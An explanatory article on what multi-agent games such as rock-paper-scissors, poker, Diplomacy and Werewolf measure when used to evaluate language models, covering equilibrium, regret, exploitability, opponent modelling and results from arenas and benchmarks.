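# What multi-agent games that require modelling other players measure in AI evaluation

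## Why some games cannot be won without modelling the other players

Researchers often evaluate AI models by having them play games against one another, but what the result shows about a model depends a good deal on the game. Some games, such as chess and two-player poker, have a strategy that is safe against any opponent, and a player who has found it can ignore who the opponent is. There is no strategy with a useful guarantee of this kind in the negotiation board game Diplomacy, the hidden-role game Werewolf, or bargaining over many rounds. A player does well in these games only by working out what the others want, believe and will do.

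Game theory explains the difference, which two small games can illustrate: rock-paper-scissors, and three people dividing a sum of money by majority vote.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock, paper, scissors, two players choose their moves at the same moment. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so this is a *zero-sum game*. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing moves, and it may involve chance. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as a probability distribution over the player's actions. "Always play rock" is a strategy, and so is "play each move with probability 1/3".

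In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player picks each move with probability ⅓. If the opponent plays rock, the player ties with rock, wins with paper and loses with scissors, so the average score is ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0. The average is also zero against paper and against scissors, so it stays zero however the opponent mixes the three moves.

If both players choose this way, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with this property, one for each player, is called an *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash).

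Now let the opponent play rock every single round. The equilibrium player still averages zero. A player who notices the pattern switches to paper and takes one point a round. Paper is the *best response* to always-rock, meaning the strategy that earns most against a given set of other players. The reward a player missed by not playing the best response to the opponents it met is its *regret*. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who set language models against opponents of exactly this kind, write the regret over T rounds as

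$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

where $r_t^{*}$ is what the best response earns in round t and $r_t$ is what the player earned. Over 100 rounds against always-rock, the equilibrium player's regret averages 100.

Always playing paper carries a risk of its own, since an opponent who catches on will switch to scissors and win every round. *Exploitability* puts a number on that risk: it is how much a strategy loses against the opponent best suited to beat it. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, measure the loss from the value of the game, which is the average a player gets when both sides play an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero. The arithmetic for a cautious player, a bold one and one in between looks like this:

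| Strategy | Average per round against always-rock | Regret per round against always-rock | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper half the time, rock and scissors a quarter each | ¼ | ¾ | ¼ |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Regret depends on the opponent a player actually faced, while exploitability depends on the most damaging opponent it could have faced, so one can be zero while the other is high. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, describe the same trade-off in general terms. A player can start with the equilibrium strategy and shift towards exploiting the weaknesses it observes, but outside certain restricted cases this makes the player exploitable too, because the opponent may also change strategy at any moment.

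### Why the equilibrium player never loses on average

Suppose Ann and Bob are playing a two-player zero-sum game, both use equilibrium strategies, and Ann averages v. If Bob changes his strategy while Ann keeps hers, he cannot gain, by the definition of equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, Ann does worse only if Bob does better, so she still averages at least v whatever Bob does. The guarantee fails in later cases because particular steps of this argument no longer hold.

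By the same reasoning, Bob can guarantee himself at least −v. Neither player can guarantee more, because the other can always hold them to that amount. *BL-WoLF* states the known theorem that two strategies form an equilibrium in a zero-sum game exactly when each makes its player's worst case as good as possible, and that every equilibrium has the same value. Ann and Bob therefore don't need to agree on an equilibrium beforehand, because both guarantees hold even if they pick different ones.

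If the rules treat both players alike, v must be zero, because both have the same guarantee and their scores sum to zero. Some games favour one side. Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer has the advantage in two-player limit hold'em, so "never loses on average" is true there only if the players take turns dealing. Even then, a player can lose any particular session through bad luck.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player doesn't lose on average, but doesn't win on average either. Brown and Sandholm point out that in more complicated games, opponents make bad moves, and the equilibrium player profits from them without having studied those opponents.

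### Three players and a sum of money

*Coalitional Games* (Narahari, 2012) works through several versions of a puzzle called "divide the dollar". In the majority version, three players have 300 to share, and each writes down a proposed split. If at least two write the same split, it takes effect. Otherwise, everybody gets nothing.

No player can be sure of getting more than zero in this game. Whatever player 1 writes, for example, players 2 and 3 can both write (0, 150, 150). The psychologist Andrew Colman credits the sociologist Georg Simmel with first noticing that a majority can outvote an individual in a group of three but not in a pair. Ann could be sure of at least an even result in a fair two-player game, but here anything a player gets above zero depends on whom they can win over.

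Players cannot predict the outcome of this game from its equilibria, because any split is an equilibrium if all three write it. A player who changes their split alone does not affect the result, since the other two still agree. The splits (100, 100, 100), (150, 150, 0) and (0, 0, 300) are therefore all equilibria.

The outcome is less settled if the players can talk first. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree to split the money (150, 150, 0). Player 3, who would get nothing, offers player 2 a better deal at (0, 225, 75). Player 1 would now get nothing, so he proposes (113, 0, 187) to player 3, raising player 3's share from 75 to 187. Narahari notes that in every equilibrium of this game some pair could do strictly better by changing together, so the counter-offers can continue indefinitely.

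Where they do stop depends on things the payoffs don't determine. The pair that talks first has the advantage if deals are binding, but it is better to talk last if deals are tentative. If player 1 believes that player 3 would overturn any private deal between players 1 and 2, player 1 may do best to propose 100 each and refuse everything else. That belief is a judgement about player 3 that player 1 cannot calculate from the rules.

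Ann's argument fails because an equilibrium only rules out gains for a player who changes strategy alone, and here two players change together.

The same problem arises in strictly zero-sum games, so it doesn't depend on the total payout falling from 300 to 0 when nobody agrees. Ge and colleagues describe a three-player vote, an example they trace back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all three match, nobody scores. Otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the odd one out loses 1, so the scores always add up to zero. "Everyone picks 0" is an equilibrium, and so is "everyone picks 1". But a player who has settled on 0 loses 1 point every round if the other two have settled on 1. Tossing a coin cuts the average loss to ½, and no strategy guarantees better than that, because the other two can always both pick whichever number the player picks less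 often. To break even, the player has to find out what the others are doing and join them.

Ge and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric games, whose rules treat all players alike. With more than two players, a player can secure an equal share of the total only by modelling the opponents, and only if the opponents do not adapt too freely. They also prove that in some games, when the opponents follow fixed strategies that differ from one another, even the best response to them earns less than an equal share. A poor score in a game with three or more players may therefore reflect the opponents' strategies as much as the player's judgement.

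### Two players with mixed motives

The guarantee also fails in two-player games when the players' interests partly coincide. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) called such games *mixed-motive games*. The players gain by cooperating but also have reasons to compete or defect. Schelling had wars, strikes and negotiations in mind.

His illustration puts Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate, each choosing where to get off. If Moriarty wins by finding Holmes and Holmes wins by avoiding him, the game is zero-sum. If both win by meeting, it is pure coordination. If both want to meet but each prefers a different station, it is a mixed-motive game.

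Suppose meeting at a station is worth 3 to the man who prefers it and 2 to the other, and missing each other is worth 0 to both. Game theorists usually call this game Battle of the Sexes, and *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) uses it to illustrate the problem. It has three equilibria: they meet at one station, they meet at the other, or each goes to his own favourite with probability 3/5. In the third, both men average 1.2. If Moriarty then goes to his own favourite every time while Holmes keeps mixing as before, Moriarty still averages 1.2 but Holmes drops to 0.8. Holmes has lost a third of his average payoff while keeping to an equilibrium strategy, which could not have happened to Ann.

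Holmes's best response to this stubborn Moriarty is to give in and go to Moriarty's station, for a payoff of 2. If Moriarty is only pretending to be stubborn, though, Holmes might do better by holding out. What Holmes should do depends on what he thinks Moriarty will do, and Moriarty's choice depends on what he thinks Holmes expects.

A version of the same problem affects programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that some such methods arrive at an unbeatable strategy in balanced two-player zero-sum games. This is no longer guaranteed when cooperation matters, even with unlimited computing power, because the copies may settle on conventions that no human partner shares.

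### Social modelling and the abilities that evaluators look for

*Social modelling* means forming expectations about what other players want, believe and will do, and acting on them. *Opponent modelling* is social modelling of a rival, which means predicting that player's moves from past behaviour and adjusting to them. Many AI papers use the psychology term "theory of mind" for much the same thing. The definition includes acting on expectations because a rock-paper-scissors player who correctly predicts rock every round but keeps choosing at random gains nothing from the prediction.

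In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises that are not binding, and then all move simultaneously. A player has to judge both whether an ally will keep a promise and whether the ally believes the promises it has received.

Evaluators describe what these games test in various ways, but four abilities recur. The first is predicting other players and adapting to them, which always-rock tests in its simplest form. The second is negotiating, which means finding an offer that the other side will prefer to its alternatives, as player 3 did with (0, 225, 75), and judging whether the deal will hold. The third is deceiving others and detecting deception. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* gives an example from Werewolf, where a few informed players hide among the rest, of noticing that a player's public claims don't match their votes. The fourth is weighing present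 gain against later position. For example, betraying an ally may win ground this turn but leave the traitor without allies for the rest of the game.

Other lists divide these abilities differently. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which describes a competition built on four such games, names belief attribution, opponent modelling, sustained deception and "cooperative inference", which here means guessing what a partner means by a one-word clue. However the abilities are listed, a player can have one without another. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes this point about language, treating producing a believable sentence, choosing a useful action and inferring what someone is hiding as separate objectives. A player may win a game using all of these abilities or hardly any of them.

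An evaluation needs models, a game, and a *harness*, the software that shows each model the game, takes its moves and enforces the rules. In *MINDGAMES*, a simulator keeps the full state of the game, including whatever is hidden, and sends the model whose turn it is a text description of what that player is allowed to know. The model replies in text, the simulator updates the game, and the players receive their rewards only at the end. The organisers repeat this over many games with different line-ups. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes an arena in which every model plays every other. A *rating* system such as Elo or TrueSkill then turns the results into one number per model, and that number changes more after a surprising result than after an expected one.

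## Choosing a game: optimal play against play that depends on the opponent

Whether a game requires social modelling depends on the opponents as well as the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can win more often by studying an opponent who always plays rock, but not by studying one who picks each move at random with equal probability. An evaluator who wants to test social modelling therefore has to choose both a game and an *opponent pool*, the set of models, programs or people that the tested model plays against.

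Riemer and colleagues offer a way to measure this need before any model has played. Draw two opponents, A and B, at random from the pool. Find the best response to A, play it against B instead, and note the regret per round. The average over all such draws is

$$\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\left[\frac{\Delta(\text{best response to } A,\ \text{played against } B)}{T}\right]$$

where Δ is again the regret over T rounds. If the game has several starting positions, the average runs over those as well.

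### The test on rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the pool holds three players, who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. If A is the rock player, the best response is paper. If B is also the rock player, paper wins and the regret is 0. If B always plays paper, paper ties where scissors would have won, a regret of 1. If B always plays scissors, paper loses a point where rock would have won one, a regret of 2. The average regret is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 point a round, and by symmetry it is the same whichever player A is. That is a large loss in a game where nobody can win more than a point a round.

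If the pool instead has nine rock players and one paper player, most draws produce two rock players and no regret, so average regret falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.27. A model that plays paper every round, regardless of its opponent, averages 0.9 points in this pool out of a possible 1.

A value near zero means that a strategy prepared for one member of the pool does about as well as possible against the others. This may be because the opponents are all alike, or because the game has one strategy that is best against all of them. A model can then score well without telling its opponents apart, which makes a good score hard to interpret. A bad score may still be informative. For example, a pool containing only the rock player has a value of zero, but a model that keeps losing to rock has clearly missed something.

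The formula needs care because there are often several best responses to the same opponent. Both "always paper" and "paper until the opponent plays something else, then whatever beats the last move" are best responses to the rock player. The second would also do very well against the other two players by adapting to them, which would bring the average close to zero. To learn whether a pool requires adaptation, the evaluator should therefore consider only strategies that ignore earlier rounds. If several of those tie, it makes sense to use the one that does best against the whole pool.

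A worse difficulty in large games is that nobody can compute the best response. Riemer and colleagues concede that the optimal policy is often unknown or even unknowable, so they measure a model's play by total reward instead. A rough way to test whether the best strategy depends on the opponent is to try a few scripted strategies against each kind of opponent and see whether the same one does best every time.

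### Solved games and comparison with a solver

The clearest cases of a value of zero come from solved games. *Solving* a game means finding a strategy that secures the best result a player can guarantee from the opening position. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists which of its ten games have a known solution. The games are run on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle have language models play one another. In Four in a Row, a version of Connect Four, the first player can force a win on the standard board. A model that moves first and plays the winning strategy beats any opponent, so it gains nothing by working out whether it is facing a champion or a beginner.

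In checkers, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a player who follows the solution never loses. But several moves may preserve the draw, and a player who knows a weak opponent could win more games by choosing the moves that opponent is most likely to answer with a mistake. Nobody knows a strategy for chess that never loses; tables of perfect play cover only positions with up to seven pieces.

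An evaluator can use a solver as an opponent of fixed strength or to grade individual moves, so that a model's score no longer depends on which other players entered. A strong engine can serve similar purposes in an unsolved game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate each side's chance of winning after every move. The February 2026 models were roughly level in the opening and diverged in the middle game. No program could grade a Diplomacy message this way, because the value of a promise depends on whether its recipient believes it.

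Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, combined both kinds of game in one benchmark, arranged as a ladder. At the bottom are 1,280 planning puzzles with no other player. Next come tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess against a solver or engine. Above them is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to draw conclusions from one another's hints. Diplomacy is at the top. The results are from early 2025 and say nothing about current models, but they illustrate what such a ladder can and cannot separate. Here are two of the models, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its ordinary chat model GPT-4o:

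| Task | Measure | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning alone | Puzzles solved | 58.6% | 8.8% |
| Tic-tac-toe against a perfect solver | Games drawn | 70% | 0% |
| Connect Four against a solver | Games drawn | 0% | 0% |
| Chess against Stockfish | Games drawn | 0% | 0% |
| Chess against Stockfish | Moves among the engine's top three | 45.9% | 32.2% |
| Hanabi, two players | Points out of 25 | 16.4 | 6.6 |
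| Hanabi, five players | Points out of 25 | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| Diplomacy, four players, no talking | Supply centres held at the end | 17 | 15 |
| Diplomacy, four players, with talking | Supply centres held at the end | 10 | 17 |

o1's performance drops most steeply between tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, which is a bigger game but makes the same social demand. (A loss to the solver also means little when the solver moves first, since even a perfect opponent would then lose.) So when a model does badly near the top of the ladder, the size of the game may be the reason, and the evaluator needs a further check before attributing the result to weak social modelling.

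The two Diplomacy rows come closer to isolating the social part because they differ only in whether the players can negotiate. o1 ended with 17 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, when players could not negotiate, and 10 when they could. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social exchange disrupts the planning of otherwise capable models. But 85% of o1's moves succeeded with negotiation, compared with 70% without it, which fits poorly with disrupted planning. Negotiation may instead have helped the other players combine against a strong rival. That would be a failure of diplomacy rather than of planning, and a count of supply centres can't distinguish the two.

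Yao and colleagues compared models' Hanabi scores with those from 54,977 human games on the hobby site BoardGameGeek, and every model scored below the first quartile of human scores. This comparison is easier to interpret than a loss to Stockfish because it puts models and people on the same scale in the same game, although people who record their games on a hobby site are probably keener than average.

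### Poker against a program that never adapts

In two-player poker, programs can come close to the safe strategy, but there is also plenty of room to exploit weak opponents, so the choice of opponent pool matters a great deal. GTO Wizard, which sells training software to poker players, has a program that plays close to an equilibrium ("GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal"). In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), language models each played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against this program, without calculators or other tools. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack. Both sides began every hand with 200 big blinds, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

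All the models lost. In March 2026 the best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after an adjustment for luck. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4, but the margins of error are too wide to rank these three. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, lost 136, more than twice the 65 lost by a script that folded whenever it could.

A loss of 16 is large by human standards, since strong professionals win around 5 per 100 hands. But in 2022 the same program beat Slumbot, the last winner of the main annual contest for poker programs, by 19.4. Unless the program has become much stronger since then, the best language model of March 2026 was about level with that specialised champion from 2018.

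Provost and colleagues split poker errors into two types. A *value mistake* is a move that an equilibrium player would never make and that loses chips on average even against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is making a move too often or too rarely when an equilibrium player would make it some of the time.

An opponent that never adapts can reveal only value mistakes. Suppose an equilibrium player holding a certain hand raises 70% of the time and calls 30%. Against an equilibrium opponent, raising and calling must earn the same on average. If one earned more, the player would gain by always choosing it, and the strategy wouldn't be an equilibrium. A model that always raises with this hand therefore loses nothing, as long as the opponent doesn't adapt. In rock-paper-scissors, all mistakes are frequency mistakes like this one.

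GPT-5.3 had such a habit. When the opponent opened with a raise, it raised again with only its best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent would soon learn to fold to the second raise. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adjust to individual opponents, so it kept calling with weaker hands when it could have guessed GPT-5.3's cards. Provost and colleagues suspect that all the models are highly exploitable for this reason, but their benchmark can't measure how exploitable they are.

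A model also could not have gained much by studying the program. A pool with one member scores zero on Riemer and colleagues' test, and a near-equilibrium player leaves almost nothing to exploit. The losses measure a model's knowledge of poker and how carefully it tracks the state of the game. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit, and such mistakes lose chips against any opponent.

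### The same game against other models

On Kaggle Game Arena, language models play the same form of poker against one another. The organisers designed the matches to reward opponent modelling. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues divided each pairing into episodes of 100 hands. A model sees the full record of the current episode, including both players' private cards from every finished hand, even if someone folded. Its instructions are to play near the equilibrium by default and to deviate when it spots a weakness in its opponent. Ten models played 20,000 hands per pairing, 900,000 in all. The organisers dealt each set of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

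Three models appear in both studies. Their results, in big blinds per 100 hands, come out in a different order:

| Model | Against GTO Wizard's program | Against nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +27.1 |

Grok 4 did about as badly as the folding script against the program, but finished third of ten against its peers. The pool of opponents seems to explain much of the difference, although Game Arena also used stacks half as deep and different prompts. Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, a small model that lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands and accounted for about two thirds of the four losing models' combined losses. A player who is good at taking chips from GPT-5 mini will have a high average in this pool however it does against the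 other models.

GPT-5.2 won overall with an average of +46.6 and beat all nine opponents, but the average doesn't show whether it did so by modelling them. GPT-5.2 voluntarily put money in on 96% of its hands, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on only 55% and, when it held the big blind, folded to 44% of opening raises. Constant pressure on a player who folds that much is profitable from the first hand and requires no study of the opponent. Playing nearly every hand isn't enough to succeed, though, since GPT-5 mini also did so without success. To credit GPT-5.2 with opponent modelling, an evaluator would need to show that it played differently against different opponents.

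One answer to this problem is to publish several measures instead of one. *Poker Arena* (2026) rates seven models on nine aspects of play over 50 tournaments, and four models lead on at least one aspect. The model that ranks as "best at poker" therefore depends on the measure, even when the game and the set of players stay the same.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf on Game Arena

Game Arena opened with chess in August 2025 and added poker and Werewolf early in 2026. According to Google, chess tests strategic reasoning and long-term planning, and poker tests how well models handle risk by inferring opponents' hands and adapting to their styles. Werewolf is meant to test "soft skills" such as communication and negotiation, along with the ability to deceive and detect deception. In Game Arena's version, eight models play by talking and voting, and two of them are secretly werewolves.

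In the February 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess table with ratings of 1325 and 1297, ahead of o3 at 1009 and GPT-5.2 at 933. The same two models led Werewolf, over about 31,500 games. This makes it harder to treat a Werewolf ranking as a measure of social skill, because chess involves no conversation or hidden information. The two Gemini models may have been good at two unrelated things, or both games may have largely rewarded a more general ability.

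Poker was an exception to this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro lost money, while Claude Opus 4.5, which had a chess rating of only 236, made a solid profit. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the games draw on distinct kinds of strategic competence. They may be right, but a mismatch between two rankings isn't enough to identify which abilities differ. Gemini 3 Pro may have lost because it failed to read its opponents, or just because it folded too often.

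The chess ratings measure more than planning. The harness doesn't list the legal moves, and a model loses if it fails four times in a row to produce one. Weaker models made more illegal moves as games went on, so their lower ratings partly reflect losing track of the board. The organisers worried that the models were reciting memorised lines, because every model favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. When they started games from 20 different openings, the ranking stayed much the same.

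*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that every Game Arena metric is an outcome: a win, a stack of chips, or a share of the votes. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also publish other statistics alongside the rankings, such as how often each model folds or attempts an illegal move. But the rankings record only that a model won, and the claim that it won through social reasoning is inferred from the game's design.

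### Ten games and 39 models

Plomecka and colleagues report that by November 2026 the arena had grown to 147,015 matches among 39 models. A single rating combines the results, with every game counting equally. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 361, Claude Fable 5.2 at 356 and GPT-6 Astra at 313.

The split between chess and poker has persisted in newer models. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks sixth of 39 at chess and last of 28 at poker, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranks second from last at chess and twelfth at poker. GPT-6 Astra leads the poker table. The three models above it in the combined ranking haven't played poker, because the poker results date from early October, so their combined ranks don't measure how they would handle a bluff.

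The choice of games also limits what the combined rating can show about social modelling. Five of the ten are board games with nothing hidden: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Two more, poker and Dark Hex (a board game in which each of the opponent's stones is invisible until a player tries to play on the same cell), are zero-sum contests without conversation. Werewolf isn't included.

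In Bargaining, one of the three remaining games, two players divide books, hats and basketballs by exchanging offers and messages. Each has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The game is mixed-motive, but the rating reduces each match to a win, a draw or a loss, so it records which player did better but not how much the two gained together.

The other two are team games. In Word Association, one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which words on the board it refers to. In the Coin Game, two partners collect coins but cannot communicate, so they have to work out from each other's movements which colours to leave alone. Both members of a team are copies of the same model, so they may succeed because they share habits rather than because they understand each other, a problem that Bakhtin and colleagues described in programs trained against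 themselves. A model could do well in these games and still confuse a human partner or a different model. To test for that, an evaluator would have to team the model with humans or other models.

Plomecka and colleagues try to separate the abilities after the games are played. They asked 15 researchers to rate each game from 0 to 5 on six demands, including social and mental-state reasoning, and averaged each model's results using those ratings as weights. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost identical overall ratings at the time, but Opus 5 was stronger on planning and spatial reasoning, while Sol was stronger on the social dimension and won their poker match 118 to 82. This is more useful than a single number, but the social score is still a weighted average over all ten games. If the raters gave chess even a small social demand, winning at chess raises a model's social score a little.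 The paper lists games with more than two parties and games with mixed motives among the gaps to fill.

Cost will affect the choice too. Poker accounted for 20% of the matches but 73% of the money spent on running the models, because a single match lasts 100 hands and takes more than 250 calls to each model. Opponent modelling is expensive to test because it requires long records of past play.

The table below covers eight games. Its last column assumes that the agent plays with a varied pool of other players. A good result shows less if the agent plays against a single fixed opponent or in a team with copies of itself.

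| Game | Players | Hidden information | Talk | Is some strategy safe against anyone? | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, repeated | 2 | Only the simultaneous move | None | Yes, but it only breaks even | Noticing a pattern and acting on it |
| Four in a Row | 2 | None | None | Yes, and known: the first player wins | Looking ahead, or knowing the solution |
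| Chess | 2 | None | None | Yes in principle, but unknown | Planning and keeping track of the board |
| No-limit poker | 2 | Private cards | None | Yes, and programs come close to it | Sound play under uncertainty; opponent modelling only if play changes with the opponent |
| Hanabi | 2–5 | A player's own cards | Restricted hints | No, the result depends on the partners | Working out what a partner means |
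| Bargaining | 2 | Each side's values | Offers and messages | No, a player can be sure only of zero | Finding a deal the other side will accept |
| Werewolf | 8 on Game Arena | Roles | Open discussion | No | Persuading, deceiving or detecting deception, though the result alone doesn't show which |
| Diplomacy | 7 | Private messages and simultaneous orders | Private negotiation | No | Building and judging alliances, mixed with planning on a large board |

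## Measuring whether a model predicts other players and adapts to them

Evaluators have to show both that a model can predict what another player will do and that it adapts its own play accordingly. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict *literal theory of mind* and the ability to adapt *functional theory of mind*. Tests designed for people rarely separate the two, because a person who expects an opponent to play rock every round of rock-paper-scissors will reliably play paper. Language models sometimes predict the opponent's move but don't adapt to it, so each ability needs its own measure.

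### Prediction error, regret and the gap between them

To measure prediction, the evaluator asks the model before each round what the other player will do next. The prediction error over T rounds is the share of wrong answers:

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_t \neq a_t]$$

Here $a_t$ is the other player's move in round t, $\hat{a}_t$ is the model's prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Riemer and colleagues define the error more generally, as any distance between predicted and actual behaviour, so it also covers predictions about goals or beliefs.

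In some games, moves lie on a scale, so a prediction needs to be scored by its distance from the actual move. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play out nuclear crises and predict each turn how far the opponent would escalate on a numbered scale, where 175 stands for nuclear posturing and 850 for a strategic nuclear threat. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, which a count of right and wrong answers would not have shown. The averages don't show that the models were often accurate but sometimes badly wrong at the moments that mattered most.

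Regret, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, measures adaptation. It is the best response's reward minus the model's, summed over the rounds: $\Delta = \sum_t (r_t^{*} - r_t)$.

Riemer and colleagues add a third quantity that connects the two. It is the regret the model would have had if it had acted on its own predictions:

$$\Delta_{\text{pred}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t^{\text{pred}})$$

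where $r_t^{\text{pred}}$ is the reward from playing the best response to the model's prediction for that round.

Against an opponent who always plays rock, a model that wrongly predicts scissors would play rock and tie, scoring 1 point less than if it had played paper. If it wrongly predicts paper, it would play scissors and lose, scoring 2 points less. If its mistakes divide evenly between the two, it would miss an average of 1.5 points per mistake, so a model that is wrong 8% of the time would miss 0.12 points a round by following its predictions. If the same model misses 0.5 points a round, the other 0.38 comes from not acting on its predictions.

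The subtraction works best when the opponent ignores the model's moves. If the opponent reacts to them, different moves by the model would have changed the opponent's later moves, so the evaluator cannot calculate the result from the match record. The evaluator then has to run new matches in which a program turns the model's predictions into moves.

### A hundred rounds against one move

Riemer and colleagues tested several open models in 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. In every round, the opponent played the same move, which was chosen at random before the match. The researchers used separate prompts to get the model's own move and its prediction of the opponent's move.

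| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Random play misses 1 point a round against this opponent. LLAMA-2 70B Chat missed only slightly less, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time. The simple program predicts by counting the opponent's past moves. It picks its own moves by trying each one and tracking the points each earns, and this experimenting accounts for most of the 8 points it missed over a match.

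The version of LLAMA-2 70B without chat training predicted the other player's moves better than the chat version but played worse. Riemer and colleagues find this unsurprising because a base model has learned only to continue text, and a record of a hundred identical moves is easy to continue. Chat training moves the model towards making decisions and away from pure prediction.

Riemer and colleagues tested whether prediction was the obstacle by telling a newer model, LLAMA-3 70B, what the opponent was about to play. The model still missed out on 0.24 points a round, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. The moves had neutral labels such as J and F, so the model had to work out which beat which from the list of payoffs or from earlier rounds. Deleting the payoffs from the prompt reduced the shortfall to 0.10. The researchers conclude that the models had trouble reasoning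 over a long prompt.

### A partner who takes turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in a game with mixed motives. They had GPT-4 play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose one of two places. A player scores 10 points if they meet at that player's favourite place and 7 if they meet at the other's. GPT-4's partner was a program that alternated between the two places, as pairs of people often learn to do.

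GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every round, while its partner alternated between the two. It scored 10 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 5. Alternating with the partner would have averaged 8.5. Yet when Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it got the pattern right from round 5 onward, or from round 3 when it was shown the same match as an outside observer.

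When GPT-4 was asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round 5. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played with the version that predicted first coordinated more often and earned more in this game. They were also more likely to believe they were playing with a human.

The question used to measure a model's prediction may also improve its play, which is awkward for an evaluator. It doesn't always improve play, since a large gap remained when Riemer and colleagues tried the same prompt on open models.

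The study's other main game, the prisoner's dilemma, is less suited to measuring adaptation. If both players cooperate, they earn 8 points each, and if both defect, they earn 5 each. If only one defects, that player earns 10 and the other gets nothing. When GPT-4 played a program that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the match, it never cooperated again. Akata and colleagues describe this as unforgiving. When they told GPT-4 in advance how the program would behave, it defected in every round. But against a partner who will cooperate regardless, defecting earns 10 a round instead of 8. A selfish player who predicted the program perfectly would therefore play as GPT-4 did, and so would a player who always defects without considering the partner. The game can distinguish these two players only if some partners in the pool reward cooperation and punish defection.

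### Reasoning models and opponents that learn

All these models are old, and newer ones do much better against simple opponents. Riemer and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Against one-move opponents in rock-paper-scissors, it missed 0.07 points a round, about the same as the simple program.

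The model predicted only 64% of the other player's moves correctly and would have missed out on 0.54 points a round by acting on its predictions, yet it played far better than those predictions would suggest. Riemer and colleagues call the result puzzling and wonder whether training in reasoning reduces a model's ability to predict. Alternatively, the model's answer to a separate prompt may not reflect what it takes into account when it chooses a move, in which case a poor prediction score doesn't prove that it failed to notice a pattern.

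The same model struggled against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. A player can beat this opponent every round by playing whatever beats its own last move. The model missed 0.91 points a round, close to the result of random play, while the simple program missed 0.22.

By early 2026, the leading models no longer showed the gap that Riemer and colleagues found, at least against opponents with a fixed pattern. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared them with 411 people who had played repeated rock-paper-scissors against a range of programs. The models won more often than the people and beat more complex programs, without extra software. Every program had a pattern that an attentive player could exploit completely, and the only way to keep winning was to find the pattern and act on it.

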